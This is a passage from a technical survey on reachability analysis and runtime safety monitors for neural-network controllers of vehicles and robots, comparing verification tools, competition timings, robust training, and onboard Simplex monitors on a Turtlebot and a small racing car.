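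The remainder has no link to the state, and it can grow from cycle to cycle. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the slowness of two older tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, to this growth. On a version of the cruise control with a different network, Verisig 2.0 took 1,512 seconds, POLAR took 312 and CORA took 2. These times come from separate publications, so part of the difference may be due to the computers used.

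Taylor polynomials also approximate poorly on wide sets. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, calculate the error for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 that some networks use instead of ReLU. For inputs from −4 to 4, the Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is off by up to 3.46, more than three times the function's range. Higher degrees make the error worse, because the series converges only up to a distance of π from the centre. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, is off by at most 0.00044. Taylor polynomials work well on narrow sets, which favours a monitor that starts from a precise measurement.

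JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and has to convert between them in every cycle. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) gives the example of the polynomial 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a², with a and b between −1 and 1. The last term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the zonotope becomes 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3. This keeps the linear terms but loses the last term's dependence on a. Repeating such conversions can soon make the result useless, so JuliaReach keeps the Taylor model of the state from cycle to cycle and replaces only the part that describes the commands.

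A star set resembles a zonotope, but its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear inequalities instead of just lying between −1 and 1. This allows exact analysis of ReLU networks. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) cuts the set in two at every undecided neuron, much as Reluplex splits a problem into cases. Each piece keeps the inequalities that describe which states lead to it, so the tool combines each command only with the states that produce it.

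As in Reluplex, every undecided neuron can double the number of pieces, and every further control period can split them again. Tran and colleagues therefore also offer a variant that keeps a single, larger star per step. Using star sets, they found all the starting conditions from which an emergency braking system is provably safe, whereas an older method based on polyhedra could not prove the system safe. However, their car model was linear, and finding the exact range of a neuron's input requires solving optimisation problems. The tool NNV is based on star sets. It was one of five tools in the 2025 competition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) but did not take part in 2026.

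CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state variables, the same method that produced the bound 0.5x + 1.25y − 8.25 for the toy network. These bounds preserve the command's dependence on the state, and computing them takes little more than matrix multiplication. But linear bounds cannot follow a curved function exactly, and the gap between them widens as the set of states grows. CROWN-Reach therefore splits the initial set into smaller ones.

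immrax has the cheapest method. In its simplest form, it stores only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable and simulates all these bounds together, as a single trajectory of a system with twice as many variables. For the cruise control, this means one simulation with 12 variables. Linear bounds on the network slow the widening of the box. For harder benchmarks, immrax uses sets with slanted sides.

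### The results

All times are in seconds. The last column divides the fastest proof time by the control period. It excludes immrax, which analyses a slightly different system. "Undecided" means the tool gave no answer for the full initial set, and a dash means Sasaki and colleagues report no result.

| Benchmark | Control period | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax | Fastest proof, in control periods |
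|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS (proved cases) | 1 | 10 | 0.12–0.22 | 0.27–0.39 | up to 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| Cart on a spring, tanh network | 0.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU network | 1 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – | 2.9 |
| Cruise control | 0.1 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 4.9 |
| Navigation, robust network | 0.2 | 6 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 11 |
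| Single pendulum | 0.05 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.65 | 4.1 | violated | 13 |
| Attitude control | 0.1 | 3 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 0.92 (unclear) | 32 |
| Unicycle | 0.2 | 10 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – | 35 |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 | 5 | 33.4 | 3,466 | undecided | – | 334 |
| Navigation, ordinary network | 0.2 | 6 | 412 | 135 | undecided | – | 674 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 0.05 | 1 | undecided | 67.3 | 825 | – | 1,347 |
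| Pole on a cart | 0.02 | 10 | 227 (smaller initial set) | undecided | – | – | 11,361 |
| Airplane | 0.1 | 2 | violated | violated | violated | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 | 40 | undecided | – | undecided | – | – |

Proofs finished within one control period only for VerticalCAS and the cart on a spring. Both have long control periods. VerticalCAS also has small networks and a plant model that takes only a few additions and multiplications to compute each second of flight.

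The tools took between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds to analyse the cruise control. All of them finished in less than the five seconds of driving they covered, but none finished within the control period of 0.1 seconds. That may be fast enough for some purposes, because a proof that covers the next five seconds is still valid when the next command arrives. A monitor could start a new analysis every half second and rely on the previous proof in the meantime, provided the car behaves like its model. The delay matters when something new happens. If a van cuts in, a car at 30 metres per second travels another 15 metres before JuliaReach finishes and 95 metres before CORA does.

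Even this arrangement fails for the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables. Its initial position and velocity along each axis can be anywhere within ±0.4 metres and ±0.4 metres per second. CORA took 33 seconds to analyse five seconds of flight. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach produced a proof only after its developers reduced each range to ±0.004.

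Nobody solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must slow down as it approaches another one. Its speed must not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus 0.00205 times the distance in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this non-linear requirement. The initial set also leaves almost no room for error. At the closest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396, so an over-approximation that adds 0.01 to the speed overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach completed the proof in 7 seconds when the initial velocities were halved.

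Several other results also cover less than the original problem. CORA verified the pole on a cart only for an initial set with each side cut to 40 per cent. In VerticalCAS, the pilot can usually choose between three accelerations every second, which gives up to 59,049 sequences in ten seconds. The tools instead followed one fixed rule, always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The requirement held for two of four initial descent rates under the first rule and for one under the second. The violations are less alarming than they sound because the requirement applies to vertical distance during the first ten seconds, and the aircraft take 25 seconds to lose their horizontal separation.

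immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of once per period. This can change the answer. With continuous updates, the single pendulum violates its requirement, while the other three tools proved that it meets the requirement when the controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list the immrax result as a violation in one place and as a proof in another. The 0.12 seconds for the cruise control therefore apply to a car that doesn't quite match the benchmark.

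All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. None takes more than 12 inputs, so the results provide little evidence about controllers that work directly from camera images.

Progress has also slowed. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, returning tools became up to ten times faster in 2024. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found only slight gains for CORA and NNV in 2025, on the same benchmarks and hardware. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes in 2026, but its developers had rewritten the code partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed it down. The list of solved benchmarks hardly changed. By contrast, the time needed to check a network in isolation fell from hours to seconds within eight years.

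### Training a network for an easier proof

In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and reach a goal around the origin after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues provide two networks of the same size for it, one with ordinary training and one trained for robustness. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, a factor of about 180. JuliaReach could verify only the robust network. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the robust network, where it split the initial set into 25 parts instead of 640.

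The training method comes from Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a controller tries out commands and adjusts its weights to increase its expected reward. Wendl and colleagues surround each state s with a small box of radius ε and pass the whole box through the network as a zonotope. The result is a set of commands with centre c. For a controller with a single command, the simplest version of the method amounts to maximising

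Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · ln(width of the command set),

where Q is the expected reward and η sets the weight of the penalty. The network thus learns to give similar commands in similar states.

A narrower set of commands makes the set of next states smaller, which leaves fewer undecided neurons and narrower error bands in the next cycle. CORA had to split the problem repeatedly to verify the ordinary network but verified the robust one without doing so.

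With the correction u = −0.5x, plain intervals grow to ±58 in ten steps, while the true error falls below 0.001. If the controller reacts less strongly, with u = −0.1x, the intervals grow only to ±2.6, but the true error falls only to 0.35. Wendl and colleagues report the same conflict between tight bounds and performance. One of their robust controllers for a drone reached its goal later than the ordinary one because it climbed more slowly, and such controllers can perform worse when disturbances are small.

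The training method penalises the size of zonotopes, and CORA uses sets that generalise zonotopes. The method's developers also work on CORA. These links may explain why CORA gains so much more than CROWN-Reach, but tools with other set representations also benefit. In the experiments of Wendl and colleagues, NNV failed on the ordinary network and verified the robust one, although it took 1,903 seconds.

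With this training method, controllers could be verified for disturbances up to nine times larger than with other methods. Training against individual, deliberately chosen disturbances helped against disturbances of that kind but did not improve the guaranteed performance. In the version that penalises only the set of commands, training on the navigation task took a little under twice as long as usual. A developer spends this extra time once, while a monitor would save time at every check. The method doesn't guarantee that a proof will succeed, so verification is still necessary.

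### From the server to the vehicle

A monitor that starts from a measurement often does not need to split the initial set. For the cart on a spring with the ReLU network, JuliaReach split the initial set into 240 boxes and analysed them one after another in 66 seconds, about 0.27 seconds per box. A monitor that knows the state to within one such box needs only one of these analyses, which fits easily into the one-second control period. For the double pendulum, JuliaReach used 72 boxes. If it also analysed them one after another, each took about 11 seconds, or 229 control periods.

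Once no splitting is necessary, shrinking the initial set saves little more computing time. JuliaReach still took about 10 seconds for the quadrotor with ranges of ±0.004, because it had to go through all 50 control periods. That is 0.2 seconds of computing for every 0.1 seconds of flight, and few drones outside a laboratory can measure their position to within four millimetres.

Shortening the horizon saves more time. If computing time is proportional to the horizon, JuliaReach would need 2 seconds to analyze one second of the quadrotor's flight, which is still 20 control periods. CORA would need about 0.4 seconds, or two control periods, for one second of the robust navigation controller. JuliaReach would need about 0.1 seconds, exactly one period, for one second of the cruise control. These estimates are for the server and don't include time for sensors or for the network itself.

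Onboard computers are weaker than the server, especially for tools that rely on parallel work. The quadrotor problem is split into 1,024 parts, which the server's 64 cores can process in 16 rounds. The 14 cores of a Jetson Thor would need 74 rounds, even if each core were as fast as the server's and had nothing else to do. Nesti and colleagues had only one core for their safety functions and about one four-thousandth of the server's memory.

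A monitor also has to finish every time, which is the harder requirement to meet. The competition reports one computing time per problem, measured after the developers have tuned their tools to it. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and the team chose the number of boxes separately for each benchmark. CORA's developers also tuned their parameters for all benchmarks. On board, no one can retune the tool between measurements, so the same settings would have to work in every state the vehicle may reach. The published times don't show how often fixed settings would fail or how long the slowest case would take.

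Shen and Chou (2026) still describe existing reachability tools as often too slow or too conservative for planning during operation. These tools come closest to being practical on slow vehicles with small networks, and at least one wheeled robot has run a full closed-loop analysis while driving.

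## A wheeled robot that runs the full analysis while it drives

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, ran a closed-loop analysis inside the control loop of a simulated Turtlebot 3 Burger, a small research robot with two driven wheels. The analysis ran on a laptop with an i7 processor, so the experiment shows whether the analysis can keep up with a moving robot on an ordinary computer, but not whether the robot's own computer could run it.

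The Turtlebot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second. Its laser scanner turns 300 times a minute, so a full scan takes 0.2 seconds, and the monitor also runs every 0.2 seconds. In that time the robot moves at most 4.4 centimetres, while the car on cruise control would cover six metres. The plant has only three states: the robot's position x and y and its heading θ. The standard equations for such a robot are

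dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω,

where v is the forward speed and ω the rate of turning. A neural network with two layers of 64 neurons steers the robot through a left turn with obstacles in the way.

### How POLAR-Express follows the network and the robot

The analysis tool is POLAR-Express (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a faster successor to POLAR. Like CORA and JuliaReach, it passes a set of states through the network, computes how the plant moves over one control period, and repeats. It represents both the network and the plant with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus a remainder interval. The polynomials always use the initial state as their variables, so after five periods the robot's computed position is still a formula in its starting position and heading. This keeps the link between state and command from one period to the next, except for what has gone into the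 remainder.

Within a layer, the tool first multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weights and adds the constants. It then has to pass the result through the neurons' activation functions. A Taylor polynomial cannot follow a ReLU past its kink at zero, so POLAR-Express uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only a continuous function. To approximate a function f between a and b with degree k, the tool samples f at k + 1 evenly spaced points and blends the samples:

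p(z) = Σ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with t = (z − a)/(b − a),

where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient.

Take the neuron from the toy steering network, whose input z lies between −4 and 12. With k = 2, the sample points are −4, 4 and 12, where the ReLU returns 0, 4 and 12. The blend is

p(z) = (z + 4)/2 + (z + 4)²/64.

The ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial p never lies below it. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap is largest at the kink, where the ReLU is 0 and p is 2.25. The true output therefore always lies between p(z) − 2.25 and p(z). The tool moves the polynomial down by half that maximum gap and uses p(z) − 1.125 ± 1.125. This error band is 2.25 wide, compared with 3 for a straight line. Degree 3 narrows it to 1.69 and degree 4 to 1.27.

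To get this error bound, the tool only has to evaluate the polynomial once, at zero. For an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, it has to compare the polynomial with the function at many points and add a margin for the error between them. For smooth functions, the tool also tries a Taylor polynomial and keeps whichever version leaves the smaller remainder. On a benchmark with two layers of 20 neurons, Wang and colleagues measured single-threaded times of 0.09 seconds for the network part of the analysis with ReLU neurons and 1.0 seconds with sigmoids.

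The remainders are plain intervals, so the wrapping effect would enlarge them. POLAR-Express avoids this by keeping each remainder symbolic. It stores the original interval and the product of the matrices that have since acted on it, and computes a numerical interval from them only at the end. In the earlier example of the rotating square, the eight 45-degree rotations multiply to the identity matrix, so the square would keep its original size. The extra work grows quadratically with the number of layers, which matters little for a network with two hidden layers.

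### The switching rule

The monitor uses the Simplex architecture. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computes the reachable set, which covers everywhere the network could take the robot over the next few control steps. If this set overlaps an obstacle, a backup obstacle-avoidance controller takes over. While the backup drives, POLAR-Express keeps computing the network's reachable set from the robot's current state, and the network regains control as soon as that set is clear of obstacles.

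The robot uses the same test to decide when to switch controllers and when to switch back. It may switch repeatedly when it passes close to an obstacle, because it lacks the two separate thresholds that Nesti and colleagues used for their pendulum.

A more serious weakness is that the analysis covers only the network. Yang and colleagues assume that the backup controller is safe, and the rule does not check whether that controller can still avoid the obstacle from the robot's current position.

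The assumption is plausible for a Turtlebot. If each step lasts one 0.2-second period, ten steps cover two seconds, and the robot travels at most 44 centimetres in that time. At its maximum turning rate of 2.84 radians per second, it can make a quarter turn in about 0.55 seconds while travelling about 12 centimetres. A car braking from 30 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared needs 3.75 seconds and 56 metres to stop, so a warning two seconds before a collision would come too late for it to stop.

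Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the backup may steer the robot into a state from which the network cannot recover. The monitor would then keep the backup in control, perhaps for the rest of the drive, and the robot might avoid every obstacle without completing the turn. They leave handling uncertainty in the system to future work.

### Seeing further against finishing in time

The analysis took less than 0.2 seconds on average with ten steps of lookahead. With fifteen steps, it took about 0.26 seconds, which is longer than the control period.

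The degree of the Taylor models also matters. With ten steps, degrees up to 3 met the limit and higher degrees did not. The models have four variables (the three states and time), so going from degree 3 to degree 4 doubles the possible number of terms to 70. Raising the degree of the Bernstein polynomials added little computation by comparison, because each has only one variable and gains one term per added degree.

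The result depends heavily on the network being small, as earlier measurements by Wang and colleagues on a six-core i7 show. Two of their benchmarks also have three states and a horizon of ten steps. The analysis took 0.05 seconds on a single thread for a network with two layers of 20 ReLU neurons, but 1.8 seconds for one with three layers of 100, nearly all of it spent on the network. A larger plant also slows the analysis. For a spacecraft docking problem with five state variables and a network of the Turtlebot's size, the tool needed 46 seconds for 120 steps, even with 12 threads. That is 0.38 seconds per step, so even a one-step lookahead would miss the Turtlebot's deadline.

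Yang and colleagues report the Turtlebot figures as averages over ten drives and give no worst-case execution time. A cautious designer could treat every late result as an alarm, as Nesti and colleagues did with late commands, but with fifteen steps the backup would then be driving most of the time.

However, missing the 0.2-second limit is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose a check takes C seconds and starts as soon as the previous one finishes. When a check returns an alarm, the last successful proof is based on a measurement 2C seconds old. If the proof covers H seconds, roughly H − 2C seconds remain for the backup to act. Ten steps cover two seconds and take about 0.2 seconds to compute, which leaves 1.6 seconds. If computing time is proportional to the number of steps, thirty steps cover six seconds and take about 0.52 seconds to compute, which leaves about five seconds. By this measure,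 the longer lookahead is safer even though it misses the limit.

This calculation works for walls and parked objects, but not for a person who steps in front of the robot. The check already running uses a scan taken before the person appeared, so the monitor may have to finish that check and run another before it reacts. Two checks take 0.4 seconds when looking ten steps ahead and about a second when looking thirty steps ahead, and the robot moves 9 or 23 centimetres in that time. A shorter paper on the tool, *POLAR-Express* by Yang, Zhan and colleagues, describes the Turtlebot analysis as looking thirty steps ahead in real time. On the laptop, that is true only if a new result about every half second is fast enough.

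### What a longer lookahead does to false alarms

The monitor also intervenes more often with a longer lookahead. The backup obstacle-avoidance controller drove for 21 seconds (27 per cent of the time) with ten steps of lookahead and 29 seconds (32 per cent) with thirty. These figures imply that the drive lengthened from about 78 to 89 seconds, and that the backup accounted for most of the increase.

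Some of this increase is probably false alarms, because the over-approximation grows with every step. Suppose the uncertainty in the computed position starts at 2 centimetres and grows by 10 per cent per step. It reaches about 5 centimetres after ten steps and 35 after thirty. If the robot will pass 30 centimetres from a wall, the ten-step analysis lets the network continue, while the thirty-step analysis switches to the backup unnecessarily.

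Two other causes are possible. A longer lookahead detects real collisions earlier, so the backup takes over sooner and drives for longer. It also takes longer to compute, which delays the result that would return control to the network. The published figures do not separate these effects. One could separate them in a simulator by restarting the robot from every state in which the backup took over, leaving the network in control, and counting the collisions.

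The three aims therefore conflict. Higher-degree polynomials give tighter sets and fewer false alarms, but take longer to compute. A shorter lookahead saves time and reduces false alarms, but leaves the backup less room. This robot allows a workable compromise because it moves slowly, has three states and uses a small network.

### Moving the analysis to a graphics processor

More parallel hardware can ease this conflict for some calculations but not all. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, running POLAR-Express with 12 threads instead of one cut the time from 1,007 to 529 seconds. On the small benchmark that took 0.05 seconds with one thread, 12 threads raised the time to 0.17 seconds, because coordinating the threads took longer than the time they saved. Extra processors can speed up the work within a control step or analyse several starting sets at once, but they cannot work on all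 the steps of one analysis simultaneously, because each step starts from the set produced by the previous one.

Taylor models are an awkward fit for graphics processors, which work best when every calculation has the same size and shape. The number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model varies. DiffReach, the tool introduced in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* in May 2026, therefore fixes the form in advance:

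F(z) = c + Az + I,

where z stands for the initial state and time, c is a constant vector, A a matrix and I the remainder interval. An optional extra term captures some of the curvature over time. For 12 states, c and A together contain 168 numbers. Full polynomials of degree 3 in the 12 states would need up to 5,460.

DiffReach bounds networks with linear functions, as α,β-CROWN does, but requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. For the neuron with inputs from −4 to 12, this gives the same band as a zonotope. The band is wider than a Bernstein polynomial would give, but it has the same form as the description of the plant. Some earlier tools converted the state to plain intervals before bounding the network, which lost the link between state and command.

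Shen and Chou ran all their experiments on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The table gives their computing times for three systems.

| System | States | Motion covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quadrotor | 12 | 2 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 2 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| Arm with ten joints | 40 | 1 second | 0.05 seconds |
| The same arm, initial set split into 512 parts | 40 | 1 second | 0.39 seconds |

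Going from 12 to 72 states increased the time by only about 40 per cent, because the graphics card processes the larger matrices in parallel. The analysis finished well before the motion it covered. For comparison, the fastest proof for the quadrotor in the 2026 competition took 33 seconds for five seconds of flight. That problem had a much wider initial set, with position and velocity uncertain by 0.4 instead of 0.05, so the hardware accounts for only part of the difference.

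The bounds were reasonably tight for the quadrotors. Along the position axes, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the region that 100,000 simulations reached. The bounds were looser for the arm. In one direction, the computed range for its tip was 1.23 wide, compared with 0.63 in simulation, and splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced the width only to 0.90. The interval tool from the competition, immrax, was slightly faster than DiffReach on a quadrotor model, but in some tests up to 95 per cent of immrax's sets became infinitely large.

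DiffReach has the same problem over long horizons. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42 per cent of the trajectories ended in infinitely large sets. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw into eight parts lowered this to 24 per cent. An infinite set overlaps every obstacle, so a monitor would raise an alarm each time, however quickly the graphics card finished. Faster hardware helps the monitor meet its deadline and can reduce false alarms by allowing more splits, but the bounds still grow with the horizon.

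### A planner that uses reachable sets

Shen and Chou use DiffReach for planning instead of for switching to a backup. Their planner generates many possible sequences of commands and predicts the outcome of each with a neural network that has learned how the plant moves. It also computes the reachable set for each sequence and gives the sequence the score

task cost + C · max(0, −G).

G is negative when the reachable set violates a safety requirement, for example by touching an obstacle, and C determines how heavily the violation counts. The planner picks the command sequence with the lowest score and can then refine it using gradients, which measure how small changes in the commands would alter the size of the reachable set. The robot carries out the first few commands, and the planner starts again from a new measurement.

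The planner produced about ten plans per second, or five with the gradient refinement, on a real Kuka robot arm that pushed a T-shaped object across a surface. Ten per second would match the cruise controller's period of 0.1 seconds. Shen and Chou describe this hardware test as qualitative and report no success rate. In simulations with large disturbances, the planner succeeded more often than one that ignored reachable sets and used a model trained in the ordinary way.

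The planner's task is easier than the Turtlebot monitor's. Each candidate plan fixes its commands in advance, so the analysis does not have to follow a network that reacts to every new state. DiffReach can do that closed-loop analysis too, but these experiments used it mainly to train the low-level controller that carries out the plan. The score also penalises unsafe plans without forbidding them. If every candidate touches an obstacle, the planner still has a lowest-scoring plan to choose, and a separate rule would have to stop the robot. The guarantee applies to the learned model of the plant, which may differ from the real plant.

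Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), from the same group, present an even faster method in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*. It plans a path together with a feedback rule that keeps the plant close to that path. Near the path, it replaces the plant's equations with linear ones, treats the resulting error as an extra disturbance, and computes a guaranteed bound on it. For the Turtlebot, this could mean replacing cos θ with 1 near θ = 0. The error is at most 0.005 if the heading stays within 0.1 radians of the path and 0.02 if it stays within 0.2. A bound that only has to hold near the path is therefore much tighter than one for all headings.

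The largest system Fang and colleagues tested has 168 states, and their fastest solutions took 15 milliseconds, or 67 per second. Many planners of this type leave out the linearisation error to save time, but they lose the guarantee as a result. Fang and colleagues show that a planner can include the error and still run at control rates. But their method computes its own controller, and the neural networks in their experiments model the plant, so it cannot check whether an existing network, such as the Turtlebot's, is safe.

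### From a desktop card to an onboard one

A Kuka arm is fixed in place and can have a workstation beside it, but a drone or a small wheeled robot has to carry its computer or depend on a radio link. Shen and Chou report no run times for an embedded processor.

In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) ran the same reachability program on a workstation graphics card, an RTX 4000 Ada, and on a Jetson AGX Thor. A pursuit problem with three states took about 5 milliseconds on the workstation and 15 on the Thor. As a rough estimate, the same threefold slowdown would mean about 0.42 seconds to analyse one quadrotor and about three plans per second for the arm. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because the RTX 4090 is considerably more powerful than the RTX 4000 Ada. Analysing two seconds of quadrotor flight might still take less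 than two seconds, but it would not fit within a control period of 0.1 seconds.

Weekly and Bayen's own method already runs fast enough on the embedded computer, and in a simulation of six firefighting drones the whole Jetson system drew only about 31 watts. The method works backwards from the collision to find, on a grid, every state from which the worst possible disturbance can force a collision within the horizon, whatever the controller does. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. With 31 points per axis, four variables need about 920,000 grid cells and twelve would need about 8 × 10¹⁷, and Weekly and Bayen stop at four. The grid also gives a numerical approximation of the set of unsafe states instead of a strict over-approximation, so a designer would need to add a safety margin.

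The Turtlebot has three states, which is within this limit. The method addresses whether any controller could still avoid the obstacle, a question the robot's switching rule leaves open, but it does not analyse the neural network.

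## A racing car that analyses the vehicle and leaves the network out

A monitor that runs beside a neural network can read the network's current command, so it only has to bound the states the plant can reach under that command. The check therefore does not depend on the network's size, and it works even if the network steers from camera images. Vanderbilt University's *Runtime (Online) Verification of Autonomous Systems with Real-Time Reachability* (2021) describes this as observing the network's influence on the plant. The disadvantage is that the monitor has no information about which commands will follow.

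Much of this work builds on an algorithm that Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson, Marco Caccamo and Lui Sha designed for the Simplex architecture in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2014).

### Can the backup still recover?

A Simplex monitor has to check whether the backup could still keep the plant safe one control period from now. Engineers usually work this out in advance, for example by simulating the backup from every point on a grid of states. With 100 values for each of 11 state variables, the grid has 10²² points, and simulating them all at one microsecond each would take 317 million years.

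Another way is to compute an ellipsoid like the one Nesti and colleagues used for their pendulum, but it leaves out many states from which the backup would recover. It includes only states in which the backup's commands always stay within the motor's limits, although the backup may still recover from other states by running the motor at full power. The shape also fits poorly, since in ten dimensions a ball of radius 1 fills only 2.55 of the 1,024 units of volume in the cube around it. The designer also has to keep a buffer inside the ellipsoid's edge, wide enough for the worst command the network could issue in one period.

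Bak and colleagues keep the ellipsoid but let the plant leave it. In every period, the monitor computes where the network's command can take the plant by the end of the period, and then where the backup would take it from there. The network stays in control if every predicted path returns to the ellipsoid without breaking a limit. The calculation can stop at the ellipsoid because an earlier proof shows that the backup keeps the plant inside it. This rule includes the next-state prediction that Nesti and colleagues left out.

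### A box with moving faces

The monitor has to compute these sets within a control period, so Bak and colleagues represented each one as a box, the simplest possible shape. The designer supplies the plant's equations and a function that gives the lowest and highest rates of change of each state variable within any box.

1. Enclose the current state in a box. With n state variables, the box has 2n faces.
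2. For each face, find the fastest rate at which the plant can carry it outwards, or the slowest if it moves inwards. Multiply this by the desired time step to get a strip next to the face.
3. Compute the rate again over the whole strip, because the plant may move faster there than at the face itself. If the strip would have to be twice as wide, or the face turns out to move outwards instead of inwards, build the strip again.
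4. Find the earliest time at which any face could cross its strip, and move all the faces forward by that amount of time.
5. Repeat from the new box until the horizon.

For example, suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value, dx/dt = x. After one second its true value is 2.718. With a desired step of 0.1 seconds, the upper face starts at 1 with a rate of 1, so its strip runs from 1 to 1.1. The rate inside the strip can reach 1.1, so the face could cross the strip in 0.1/1.1 = 0.091 seconds, and the algorithm advances time by that much. Each step multiplies the upper bound by 1.1 and the lower bound by 1.091. After 11 steps, or one second, the box runs from 2.60 to 2.85.

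The algorithm then halves the desired time step and starts again. At 0.05 seconds it takes 21 steps and computes a range of 2.66 to 2.79, and at 0.025 seconds it takes 41 steps and computes a range of 2.69 to 2.75. Each pass takes about twice as long as the one before and roughly halves the excess.

All three boxes contain the true value, so the monitor can stop after any pass and still have a sound result. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm. If one pass shows that the plant stays clear of the unsafe set, that result holds even if the box from a coarser pass overlapped the set.

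However, the first pass has to finish, since an unfinished pass covers only part of the horizon. Bak and colleagues show that this pass has a maximum length. Each step covers at least half the desired time, so a desired step of a tenth of the horizon leads to at most 20 steps, and the algorithm can rebuild a strip only a limited number of times. The method's weakness is the wrapping effect, which makes the boxes grow quickly over long horizons.

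### From a pendulum to a microcontroller

Bak and colleagues tested the rule on an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a motor of limited power. They gave the size of the region in which the untrusted controller may stay in control as 227 per cent, relative to the ellipsoid method. According to simulations, the best possible rule would reach 247 per cent. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), a later journal article, describes the region as over twice as large, so 227 per cent probably means 2.27 times the size. If so, the rule covers about 92 per cent of the states from which the backup recovers in simulation.

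For the journal article, the same four researchers also ran the algorithm on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are much simpler than a Jetson. They describe it as the first reachability computation of its kind to run in real time on embedded hardware.

A designer also has to know the algorithm's worst-case execution time. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (2021) presents a version in which one factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of steps, so the monitor can choose a precision that fits the time left before the deadline.

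### Four controllers on a small racing car

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, applied the algorithm to F1/10, a racing car at one-tenth scale with a laser scanner, a stereo camera and a Jetson TX2 computer. Their model has four state variables, the position x and y, the speed v and the heading θ. The position follows the same equations as the Turtlebot's, and the heading and speed follow

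dθ/dt = (v/0.45) · tan δ, dv/dt = −1.96v + 0.067(u + 37.2),

where δ is the steering angle, u the throttle and 0.45 metres the distance between the axles. The constants in the last equation come from fitting the model to the simulated car, and the real car has its own.

A learned controller sets the steering angle every 50 milliseconds, while a separate controller keeps the speed constant. The monitor has 25 milliseconds to bound the car's motion over the next second, assuming that steering and throttle stay the same. It computes these bounds as a series of boxes, starting with time steps of 0.1 seconds. As soon as a box touches a traffic cone or a wall, the monitor restarts with steps half as long, because the contact may result only from the bounds being too loose. Before each restart, it estimates whether it has enough time to finish.

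If the contact persists, a backup controller steers the car towards gaps between obstacles. The learned controller regains control only after 25 periods (1.25 seconds) of safe behaviour. This delay prevents the rapid switching that can occur with the Turtlebot's rule.

Musau and colleagues compared four controllers. The first is a network with 1.6 million parameters that steers from camera images. The second and third are small networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, that receive nine distances from the laser scanner. One learned by imitating a conventional controller and the other by reinforcement learning. The fourth controller multiplies 271 laser distances by a single matrix. All four trained on a track without obstacles at an assumed speed of 1 metre per second. The monitor needed no changes for any of them, whereas a closed-loop analysis of the camera network would need a model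 that generates camera images from the car's position.

The table shows the percentage of time the learned controller drove. The backup drove the rest of the time. The real-track figures are for the 25-millisecond budget.

| Controller | Simulation with cones, 0.5 m/s | With cones, 1.0 m/s | With cones, 1.5 m/s | Simulation without cones, 1.0 m/s | Real track without cones, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
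| Camera network | 78 | 54 | 38 | 79 | 10 |
| Laser network, imitation | 83 | 61 | 33 | 95 | 14 |
| Laser network, reinforcement | 43 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Single matrix | 67 | 46 | 27 | 50 | 24 |

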